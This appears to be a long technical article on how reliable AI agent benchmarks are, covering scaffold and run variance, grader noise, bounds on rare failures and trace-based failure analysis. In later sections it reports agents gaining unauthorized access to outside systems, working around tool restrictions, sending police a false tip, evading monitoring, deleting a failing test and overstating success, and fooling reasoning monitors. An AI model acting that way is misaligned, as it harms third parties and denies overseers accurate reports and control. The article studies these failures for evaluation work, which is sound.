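Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 22 benchmarks. Most of the data, 29,923 runs, came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 54 models (counting each reasoning setting of a model separately) and 13 scaffolds. The other 13 benchmarks came from Harbor Index, a small collection of difficult tasks, and were used only to check one later result. The table gives the reliabilities for the nine leaderboard benchmarks.

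| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking agents | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
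| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |

Agent rankings were reliable on every benchmark, with reliability scores of 0.935 to 0.994, while scores for model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841. Unlimited extra tasks would raise the model-ranking score by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and by 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites. By the formula, Online-Mind2Web would need about 33 scaffolds to reach 0.75, even with unlimited tasks.

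Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree when ranking the same models on the same tasks. This *inter-scaffold reliability* ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The Online-Mind2Web estimate is very rough, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577.

Some of the model reliabilities are based on very little evidence. Only one of 13 models ran in both scaffolds on USACO, a set of programming-contest problems, and only two of 24 did on SWE-bench Verified Mini. With so few comparisons, the estimates depend heavily on the starting assumptions of the Bayesian analysis. The estimate for Online-Mind2Web has more support because ten of its 13 models ran in both scaffolds. Most benchmarks also paired a general-purpose scaffold with one built for that benchmark. Results from two general-purpose scaffolds would probably agree more.

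The order of the published SciCode percentages is probably less stable than its high figure of 0.811 suggests. The analysis measures success in log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and every model scored below 10% on SciCode.

Testers rarely ran the same combination of model, scaffold and task more than once, so the data also couldn't separate run-to-run variation, unstable grading and how well a particular model and scaffold suit a particular task. *V*(rest) includes all three. This doesn't affect the limit on what more tasks can achieve, because *V*(rest) shrinks toward zero as tasks are added. But the study can't show how much repeated runs would help.

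A reliable ranking doesn't make the scores reliable. If the airline requires a success rate of 85%, an easier set of tasks or a better scaffold can lift a model above that threshold, even if it raises every model's score equally. These shared effects therefore count as error when the score matters, not just the ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and that the reliability of scores was near zero on several of them.

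### Spreading the tasks over more benchmarks

Someone who wants to know which model is best at agent work in general can treat the benchmark as another facet. A model's particular strength on one benchmark then counts as error, and averaging over several benchmarks reduces that error. For the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with nine. The Harbor Index data showed the same general pattern.

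Running fewer tasks could make testing cheaper. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, while running about 14 tasks from each would cost $8,144, with a projected reliability of 0.71. In a check using 500 random subsets with 15 tasks per benchmark, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking, and 83% of them had the same top model as the full ranking.

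Predicting results on other benchmarks is a harder test for the pooled estimates. Their model rankings agreed with those of four outside benchmarks better than rankings by simple average score did, with a mean Kendall's τ of 0.79 instead of 0.46 (τ is 1 when two rankings are identical). But three of the four comparisons covered only six or seven models, and the advantage was not statistically clear on any single benchmark.

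Pooling benchmarks can't remove the effect of a model generally working better with some scaffolds than others. With the variances that Hardy and colleagues estimated, a test that used a single scaffold could reach a reliability only slightly above 0.8, however many benchmarks it covered. The quality of the benchmarks matters as well as their number, since removing CORE-Bench Hard lowered the pooled reliability more than removing any other benchmark. The pooled ranking is also of little use to the airline, because it includes results on programming-contest problems, which the airline's agent will never have to solve.

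### One agent in 432 configurations

A scaffold is itself a bundle of choices. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied several choices separately and, unlike the leaderboard testers, repeated every combination. Their agent had to find and operate a published scientific model, such as one that estimates a galaxy's redshift from images. They changed five things:

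- the information in the prompt, from nothing beyond the task description to a full recipe (four levels);
- whether the agent wrote out reasoning and kept it for later steps (three levels);
- how firmly the prompt asked it to check its answer (four levels);
- the time limit, which was 5, 10 or 20 minutes;
- the model, in three sizes of Qwen3.5.

Together these make 432 configurations. Running each one five times on each of four tasks took 8,640 runs. Testing every combination, called a *full factorial* design, reveals interactions that changing one setting at a time would miss.

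In 42% of cases, the same configuration finished within the time limit on some runs and not on others. Wiedmann and colleagues analyzed the scores of finished runs on the three tasks where the scientific model outperforms a language model working alone. Differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance, and the rest came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration. The 39.4% figure is the intraclass correlation, which is also the reliability of a single run.

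Averaging *n* runs divides the error variance by *n*. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the *Spearman–Brown formula*, where *ρ*₁ is the reliability of one run:

*ρ*ₙ = *nρ*₁ / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*₁).

With *ρ*₁ = 0.39, five runs have a reliability of 1.95/2.56, or 0.76. Reaching 0.8, a common standard, takes seven runs.

Wiedmann and colleagues nevertheless recommend about five runs. That figure excludes runs that finished but scored little better than a trivial answer, which raises the reliability of one run to 0.46 and of five runs to 0.81. They acknowledge that selecting runs by their result can bias the estimate. Users can't discard the bad runs, so the larger number of runs is the safer guide.

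Even seven runs may be too few to choose between two similar configurations. The 432 configurations range from almost no help to a complete recipe, and differences that large are easy to detect. After five runs on the galaxy task, the 95% interval for one configuration's average typically extended in each direction by 92% of the gap between a trivial score and the scientific model's score. On the fourth task, a set of astronomy questions, nearly every run relied on the same weak astronomy model. The configurations therefore hardly differed, and reaching a reliability of 0.8 among the serious attempts would have taken 54 runs.

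The effect of the time limit also depended on the model. A longer limit lowered the small model's average score and raised the large model's. Part of the small model's decline came from weak runs that now had time to finish and receive a score. The decline disappeared when Wiedmann and colleagues kept only configurations with at least three finished runs at every time limit.

The amount of information given to the agent had the largest effect on all three tasks, ahead of the choice of model. This is partly because of the levels tested, since going from no help to a full recipe is a bigger change than moving to a larger model from the same family. On the galaxy task, every finished run with the recipe matched the scientific model's score, while the average at each of the other three levels was far below it. With a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit mattered more than the information,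 so a developer can't assume that the setting worth improving for one model is the right one for another.

### The same agent on a larger machine

An agent's success rate can change with the computing resources available to it, even when the model, scaffold and tasks stay the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The company ran one Claude model under six resource settings, ranging from a limit of exactly the amount the benchmark specifies for each task to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one.

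Each task runs in a *container*, a closed-off environment with its own share of memory and processor time. The operator sets a guaranteed amount of these resources and a hard limit, and the system kills a container that exceeds the limit. In the strictest setup, the limit equaled the guaranteed amount, so a brief jump in memory use could end a run. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of attempts in that setup, 2.1% with three times the specified resources, and 0.5% with no limit.

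Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Up to three times the specified resources, the change in success rate was within noise (*p* = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. At least 2 points of that rise must have come from runs that wouldn't have crashed with fewer resources. With more memory, agents could install large packages or run demanding test suites.

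One task asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing standard data-science tools, and under a tight memory limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The limit therefore affects which strategy succeeds, and it could change which model scores higher, though the experiment doesn't show how often that happens. Anthropic saw an effect in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied, and didn't rigorously test models from other companies.

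Even a setup change that would raise every model's score equally can distort a leaderboard, because different teams are unlikely to have run their models on the same setup. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their setups. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the right margin depends on the benchmark. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, for example, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

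Anthropic also recommends that benchmarks specify both the guaranteed amount and the hard limit, and set them so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. As with regression tests, this comparison is of little use if the trial is too small to detect a difference that matters.

### Grading the same run more than once

Language models used as graders add variation. Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) measured this for voice agents in *EVA-Bench*, where a simulated caller talks to the agent about matters such as rebooking a flight. Automated checks found that the caller made errors in 12.0% of runs, nearly always by departing from its instructions, and the system repeated those calls before grading.

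For some of the agents, they had the judge grade each run three times, then split the variance in scores into parts due to the scenario, the run and the judge. On measures that relied on a judge, differences between runs of the same scenario accounted for 40.4% to 80.4% of the variance, depending on the agent and the measure, and differences between gradings of the same run accounted for 5.5% to 37.5%. Differences between scenarios accounted for 0% to 47.3% across all measures, including those that a program scored.

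Bogavelli and colleagues conclude that the scores reflect the agents' behavior rather than measurement noise, but this holds better for some measures than others. One agent's scores for faithfulness to policy and facts on airline calls had a standard deviation of 0.25 between runs and 0.05 between gradings. Another agent's conciseness scores on such calls had a standard deviation of 0.049 between runs and 0.040 between gradings, so the judge added nearly as much variation as the agent.

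When a judge's grades are noisy, a tester can grade each run again or do more runs. Suppose differences between runs contribute 60 units of variance to a scenario's score, and differences between gradings of the same run contribute 25. Grading one run three times leaves 60 + 25/3, or about 68 units. Grading three runs once each leaves (60 + 25)/3, or about 28, because every new run also gets a new grading. Regrading makes sense only when it is much cheaper than another run.

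Neither method corrects a judge that makes the same mistake every time. To look for such mistakes, Bogavelli and colleagues compared the judges with trained human annotators. They used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between judge and human ranged from 0.777 to 0.845 across four measures, about as high as between two humans. It was lower, at 0.664, for a pass-or-fail rating of whether a conversation made acceptable progress, but kappa between humans on that rating was 0.553.

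If the airline switches judges between two tests, the scores may change even though the agent is the same. The airline can check the new judge by having it grade the old traces, whereas a new scaffold or server requires new runs.

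## How can failures too rare to show up in testing be bounded?

Suppose the airline runs its refund agent 20 times and never sees a wrong payment. The agent could still make a wrong payment in 1% of runs. At that rate, the probability of seeing no wrong payments in 20 independent runs is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so a test of this size would usually miss the problem.

A clean test does put an upper limit on the failure rate:

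1. If the failure rate is *f*, then *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ.
2. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05.
3. Solving for *f* gives *f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For small *f*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *f* is close to −*f*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | 3/*n* | Chance of missing a 1% failure | Chance of missing a 0.1% failure |
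|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | almost 0 | 5% |

The airline therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure to bound the failure rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to bound it below 0.1%. The Wilson interval for no failures in 300 runs reaches 1.3%, mainly because it is two-sided. A test that allows one failure needs about 473 runs for the 1% bound. The airline has to choose between these plans before testing starts, because extending a test after a failure gives the agent a second chance to pass.

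At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 a run, 3,000 runs cost $15,000 to $45,000, and lowering the bound by a factor of ten multiplies the cost by ten. Even a bound of 0.1% allows up to 100 failures a month if the agent handles 100,000 requests a month. The test results also apply only to the agent that was tested. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) advise developers to retest whatever a new prompt, model or tool may have affected.

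### When clean runs prove less than they seem to

The formula treats each run as a separate draw from the situations the agent will meet in use. Suppose the agent pays twice whenever the payment service is down, which happens one day in a hundred. Runs on 300 different days would have a 95% chance of including such a day. If the airline did all 300 runs in one afternoon, it would have a 99% chance of missing the problem. Similarly, running 30 requests ten times each makes 300 runs, but they can't rule out that the agent always fails on 9% of requests, because the test included only 30 different ones.

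Real incidents can share a cause too. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One outside partner had built all the tests and mistakenly left an internet connection open. The incidents involved seven runs, four of which repeated the same test and attacked the same target. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, so the seven runs amount to about one in 69 million.

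That figure is nearly useless as a failure rate because few of those transcripts came from runs under the same conditions as the incidents, and a failure that is very rare overall can still be likely when its cause is present. When Anthropic recreated elements of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time.

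The bound also fails if the agent behaves differently in use. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared agents' responses to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests with their responses in similar real situations. All six models had lower success rates in the tests than in the real situations. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the success rate, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

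For those six models, the tests made failures look more common than they were, but a tester can't assume that errors will always go in that direction. Anthropic's checks before release gave no warning of behavior as severe as that in the four incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and that couldn't be solved within the permitted limits, so no number of clean runs on its existing tests could have bounded the failure rate in that situation.

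Grading errors also loosen the bound. If the grader catches only half of all failures, 300 runs without a reported failure bound the failure rate at about 2% instead of 1%.

### How bad a failure is

A wrong refund costs the airline $180, while sending one customer's passport details to another could cost far more. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) accordingly includes the severity of a possible harm, as well as its likelihood, in what a safety test should measure. Rabanser and colleagues combine the two in a safety score, based on a classical formula for risk:

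Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation].

A language model reads the agent's traces and looks for broken rules, such as a skipped identity check or an incorrect charge. Each run that breaks a rule gets the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that breaks a rule in 8% of runs, with an average weight of 0.5 in those runs, scores 1 − 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.96.

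Rabanser and colleagues exclude this score from their overall reliability average because they regard violations as a "tail phenomenon" that a good average could hide. They treat any decline in safety as a breach of a separate, hard constraint.

The safety score can hide severe violations too, because it is an average. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of its runs scores 0.99, as does one with high-severity violations in 1%. The scale also counts the worst violation as only four times as bad as the mildest. Suppose that one request in 100 leads to a wrong refund and one in 100,000 leads to a data leak that costs $5 million. Wrong refunds cost the airline an average of $1.80 per request, and leaks cost an average of $50. Yet a test of 300 runs would have a 99.7% chance of missing the leak. A buyer would learn more from a separate count of violations at each level of severity, with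 an upper bound on the violation rate wherever the count is zero.

On the airline tasks of τ-bench, Rabanser and colleagues found that the newest models broke the fewest rules, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, and severe violations were rare. Running the 26 tasks five times each gives 130 runs. Even if none of those runs contained a severe violation, the upper bound on the rate of such violations would be 2.3%, assuming repeated runs of the same task are independent.

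Safety-critical industries set much lower limits. Aviation regulators set stricter limits for more severe hazards, with a target for catastrophic failures of below one per billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating that through testing alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore need other evidence. According to Rabanser and colleagues, aviation standards require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and nuclear engineers model the ways a plant can fail and estimate the probability of each.

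Much of that modeling combines the failure rates of separate parts. If two independent checks each miss 1% of errors, together they miss 0.01%. But Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying rates for agents that use the same model, because such agents tend to fail together. If the first agent misses 1% of errors and a checking agent misses half of those, together they miss 0.5%, fifty times the rate that multiplying would give.

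### Testing where failure is likelier

The airline can make a rare failure appear sooner by testing more of the requests that tend to cause it and then correcting for the change in the mix. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. Each run *i* gets a weight *w*ᵢ, equal to the share of its type of request in real use divided by that type's share in the test. The estimated failure rate is

*f̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ,

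where *y*ᵢ is 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded.

Suppose 1% of customers hold two bookings for the same day, and the agent refunds the wrong booking for 5% of them but makes no mistakes with anyone else. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, and there is a 61% chance that 1,000 ordinary runs would include no failures. A test with 500 double bookings and 500 other requests would produce about 25 failures. Double bookings make up 1% of real cases but 50% of the test, so each failure gets a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.05%. Ordinary sampling would need about 53,000 runs to reach the same precision.

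This comparison assumes that the agent never fails on other requests. The 500 clean runs on those requests show only that their failure rate is probably below 0.6%, which is twelve times the estimated overall rate. If one of those runs had failed, its weight of 1.98 would have raised the overall estimate to 0.25%. Importance sampling can precisely measure failures on requests already known to be risky, but it bounds failures on other requests no better than an ordinary test.

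A tester can also raise the probability that the model itself makes a risky choice, such as a particular tool call, and weight each run by the ratio of its original probability to its altered one. The ratios for all the altered choices in a run multiply together, so when runs are long, a few may have weights so large that they dominate the estimate.

### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone inputs

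Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict failures from inputs that have not yet caused any. They note that a deliberate search for failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in use, and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Their own method samples ordinary inputs and uses the fact that a question a model almost always refuses still has some small probability *p* of drawing out a harmful answer. If people send far more questions than the tester did, a few of those questions will probably have a higher *p* than any in the test. The method has four steps:

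1. Estimate *p* for each of, say, 1,000 test questions.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of questions scoring at least that high.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one question in 10,000 or 100,000 should reach, and convert that score back into a probability.

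The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Suppose the line shows that one question in 100 has a *p* of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a *p* of at least one in 10,000. Between those two points, −log *p* falls by a third, and the method assumes it falls by a third again each time the questions become ten times rarer. One question in 10,000 would then have a *p* of at least one in 460, and one in 100,000 would have a *p* of at least one in 60.

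Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated questions for each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 questions, they predicted the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The prediction was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 questions to predict 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some predictions missed by much more than a factor of ten. Underestimating the risk is the worse error for safety, and the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

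The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power, resist a shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The inputs were 100,000 sets of standing instructions. Predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the more useful cases, where no instructions in the sample had pushed that probability above 50%.

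These results cover only predictions about questions from the same source as the test questions, and at most a thousand times as many. Jones and colleagues also studied single answers, not agents that act over many steps. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, they could calculate *p* with little compute from the probabilities that the model gave to the words of one particular answer. An agent can reach the same failure through many sequences of actions, so a tester would have to estimate *p* by running each task repeatedly. Measuring a *p* of one in 10,000 that way takes tens of thousands of runs for a single task.

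The total risk can be high even when *p* is low for every input. If 100,000 requests each have a one in 50,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

### Restarting runs that are partway to failure

Some failures develop in stages. To leak a customer's details, the refund agent might have to open the wrong person's record, copy something from it into a reply, and then send the reply without noticing. *Splitting* estimates the probability of each stage separately. Suppose that each has a probability of 0.1 once the previous one has happened:

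1. The tester starts 200 runs. In about 20, the agent opens the wrong record, and the tester saves the state of each run at that moment.
2. The tester starts 200 new runs from the saved states, ten from each. In about 20, the agent copies the details, and the tester saves those states too.
3. The tester starts 200 more runs from the new states. In about 20, the agent sends the reply.

The estimated failure rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Each stage's estimate has a relative variance (its variance divided by the square of the stage's probability) of 0.9/(0.1 × 200), or 0.045. If the three estimates are independent, the relative variance of their product is 1.045³ − 1, or 0.141. With *N* ordinary runs, the relative variance is 0.999/(0.001 × *N*), so matching that precision takes about 7,000 runs. Splitting takes 600, and 400 of those are shorter because they start partway through.

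The saved states must represent the states that lead toward failure. If the tester restarts only from the most alarming state, where the agent copies the details half the time, the estimate for that stage will be five times too high. Even with a fair selection, ten runs from one state are not independent evidence. Suppose one saved state in ten always leads to the next stage and the other nine never do. Extra runs from the same state then add nothing, and if this happens at both of the later stages, the 600 runs provide only as much evidence as about 830 ordinary ones. Splitting also misses any failure that skips the chosen stages, such as when an agent pastes the wrong record straight into a message it sends.

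Researchers already use the restarting step on agents. In its assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic restarted models from points in the recorded runs. One internal research model had stopped its attack after realizing that its target was real, but it continued in most of the new runs. Anthropic was studying the causes of the behavior. To estimate how often such attacks would occur, it would also need the probability that a run reaches the restart point.

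### Finding what the grader did not count

All these methods work only if the grader detects the failure. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes behavior that a success rate could easily hide. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

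Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing while "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't forbid forms in general. In the tip form, the model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description. The police said the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

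A grader that checked only whether the agent completed a task on the page would have passed this run. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), the model submitted the tip on July 18, and neither Anthropic nor the police knew about it until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

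Pan and colleagues use accounts of incidents like these to classify causes, but decline to calculate rates from them without a record of exposure, such as hours worked or tool calls made. Reviewers who examine a defined set of runs can calculate rates because they know how many runs they examined. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a review of 8,600 real coding sessions by the research organization Transluce. The review found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions, and of agents overstating their success in around 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it couldn't get to work and then announced that it had converted the set of tests.

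Reviewers can miss failures too. Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but overlooked a group of runs that also had internet access, one of which contained the fourth incident. For the search of 481 million transcripts, software selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. This search found all four known incidents. By the formula for a clean test, finding four out of four is compatible with a search that misses up to 53% of incidents, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like when it designed the search. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the incident that concerned Anthropic most, because they treated the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation as true.

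## What can the trace of one failed run show?

Unlike the reviewers who searched Anthropic's transcripts to see whether anything had gone wrong, an engineer with the trace of a failed run knows that something did and wants to find out where and why. Huo and colleagues note that the trace of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any particular failure.

### From a log to a graph

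Tracing software commonly stores a run as a set of *spans*. Each span records one event, such as a model call or a tool call, with its start and end times, its inputs and outputs, and an identifier for the *parent* event that triggered it. In the trace of the refund agent's refusal, the span for the whole run is the parent of two model calls and a booking lookup, and the lookup's span contains the returned record. Raw logs follow no common format, but OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, now defines shared conventions for agent traces.

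An engineer or a program can turn the spans into an execution graph by adding arrows:

- The timestamps give the order of events.
- The parent identifiers show which event started which, for example when one agent hands a subtask to another.
- A *data dependency* links two events if the second used something that the first produced. In the successful refund, the $180 in the payment call came from the booking record.
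- A *control dependency* links two events if the first decided whether the second would happen. In the refusal, the words "non-refundable" probably decided that the agent would turn the customer down.

The software records the order of events and the parent of each one. In a conventional program, an engineer can work out the dependencies between events from the code, but in an agent someone has to infer many of them. A model reads its whole context before each output, so strictly speaking every later event depends on every earlier event in that context. A graph showing all those dependencies would be useless. Tools can narrow them down by matching values, such as a fare that appears in two places, or by asking another language model which earlier events mattered.

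*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, lists a method for turning flat logs into "causal graphs". But an arrow inferred from one log is a guess that one event caused another, because the log can't show what the agent would have done without the earlier event. The graph also omits events that never happened. The most important fact about the refusal is that the agent never looked up the policy, and an engineer can notice this only by knowing what the agent should have done.

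### A website in the wrong folder

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The agent, GPT-5 in a scaffold called Terminus2, had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program git tracks.

| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Searched for the repository and tried to move into it | Nothing |
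| 6 | Asked git for the current branch and tried to create a new one | Nothing |
| 7–22 | Wrote the website's pages | No errors |
| 23 | Asked git to add the finished files | "fatal: not a git repository" |

The agent had never entered the repository and built the whole site in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues call step 2 the decisive error. In their analysis, the run never recovered after step 6, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at step 23.

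An engineer reading this trace might ask several things:

- Why did step 2 return nothing? The command for changing folders, `cd`, prints nothing when it works, so the agent had some reason to think that it had worked. Zhao and colleagues write that the command silently failed. More probably, it succeeded without going anywhere. If the search finds no repository, the next part of the agent's command, `dirname`, turns the empty result into a dot, which means "the current folder".
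- Is anything missing from the trace? Git normally prints an error outside a repository, so the blank result at step 6 is odd. The scaffold may have read the terminal before the message appeared, or the published example may leave it out. If the agent did see an error there, the first visible sign came 17 steps earlier than the label suggests.
- Could the agent still have saved the run? At step 23 it could perhaps have moved the finished site into the repository. Zhao and colleagues call a run unrecoverable only in the sense that they saw no recovery in it. Measuring the chance of recovery would require new runs from that point.
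- What should change? The instructions could tell the agent to check where it is, or the scaffold could display the current folder after every command. Both repairs look sensible, but the trace can't show whether either would work.

### Sorting failures into types

One way to read many such traces consistently is to agree on a list of failure types first. The best known is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied seven frameworks for systems of several agents, on more than 200 tasks, with six expert annotators. The result was 14 *failure modes* in three groups:

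- Some concern the design of the system, as when an agent disobeys the task's instructions or repeats steps.
- Some arise between agents, as when one ignores what another has told it.
- Some concern checking, as when an agent stops too early or approves a wrong result.

The experts agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Reading traces by hand is slow, so Cemri and colleagues also had a language model apply the labels. Its accuracy against the experts was 94%, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), but its kappa was only 0.77. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 74% agreement, which is plausible if most modes are absent from most traces, because a judge who keeps answering "absent" will usually be right. *Ask Your Advisor*, which used MAST on agents that can consult a stronger model, reports 87.5% exact agreement on the main label for each run.

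A failure taxonomy suits the kind of system it was drawn from. In the systems MAST was based on, agents shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep information from each other. It finds failures that MAST doesn't cover, while three of MAST's failure modes, including the loss of conversation history, don't arise in those systems.

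Finding a failure mode in a failed run doesn't show that it caused the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out investigations, applied MAST to successful runs as well. "Incorrect verification" appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones, so for that model it was at least a strong warning sign. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. An engineer who read only that model's failed runs might not suspect that half of its successful runs had the mode too. *Ask Your Advisor* labeled only failed runs, so its counts don't allow this comparison.

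Zhao and colleagues sorted 1,184 failed runs of coding agents, from seven models in three scaffolds, by what triggered the decisive error. In 57.9% of the runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored or misread it, or never checked. In 32.8% it lacked the knowledge or skill, and in 9.4% something in the environment triggered the error. The most common single trigger, at 30.7%, was a *false premise*, in which the agent acted on an assumption it hadn't verified. In one run, an agent saw that the program `sudo` wasn't installed and concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder.

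A failure can fit more than one of these types. The refund agent's refusal is a false premise, because the agent assumed that "non-refundable" ruled out a refund. It would also fit "premature action", another of the nine triggers, in which an agent acts before making a basic check. The choice of label affects the percentages, but either one would point the developer to the missing policy lookup.

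### Naming the decisive step

An engineer who knows only the type of a failure still doesn't know where to look in a run of 50 steps. In 2025, Zhang, Yin and colleagues published Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated some of the systems, and people designed the others by hand. Annotators recorded which agent was responsible for each failure, at which step it made the decisive error, and why.

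Under the benchmark's labeling rule, a step is *decisive* if replacing it with another step, with everything before it unchanged, would have made the run succeed. The label goes to the earliest decisive step. Taken literally, this rule would nearly always select step 1, since a complete and correct plan at the start could make almost any run succeed. The rule also assumes that the replacement determines the rest of the run, but an agent that samples its words might succeed on one continuation and fail on the next. Annotators therefore have to judge which step was the first real mistake.

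Runs in Who&When average only 5.2 steps (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026, *TrajAudit*), so a random guess at the step would be right about one time in five. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) presents AgentLocate, which did better than every earlier method in the paper's comparison. When it read whole logs from the algorithm-generated systems, it named the right agent in 52% to 69% of cases but the exact step in only 23% to 38%, and the low end of that range is barely better than guessing.

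Wang and colleagues built a harder benchmark, RootSE, from 102 failed runs of four coding agents. The runs average 52 steps, so a random guess at the error step would be right about 2% of the time. Under the annotation guideline, a step is an error only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction, not while it is still weighing several ideas. Two developers labeled every run separately, and their agreement on the exact step had a kappa of 0.78. They resolved disagreements by discussion, bringing in a third expert for those that remained.

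To check the labels, the annotators corrected the labeled step in 30 of the runs and let the agent continue. All 30 then succeeded. This is good evidence that the labeled steps mattered, but the corrections also gave the agent a better diagnosis or plan than it had found itself. The annotators didn't continue the runs from the same points with the original step unchanged, so the test can't show how many would have succeeded anyway.

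The same paper introduces a tool for finding these steps, called TrajAudit, which works as follows:

1. It hides each tool result unless the result contains a code change or a word such as "error" or "exception". On average, this hides the results of 94.6% of a run's steps.
2. A language model reads the failed test and its error message, and guesses which phase of the work went wrong.
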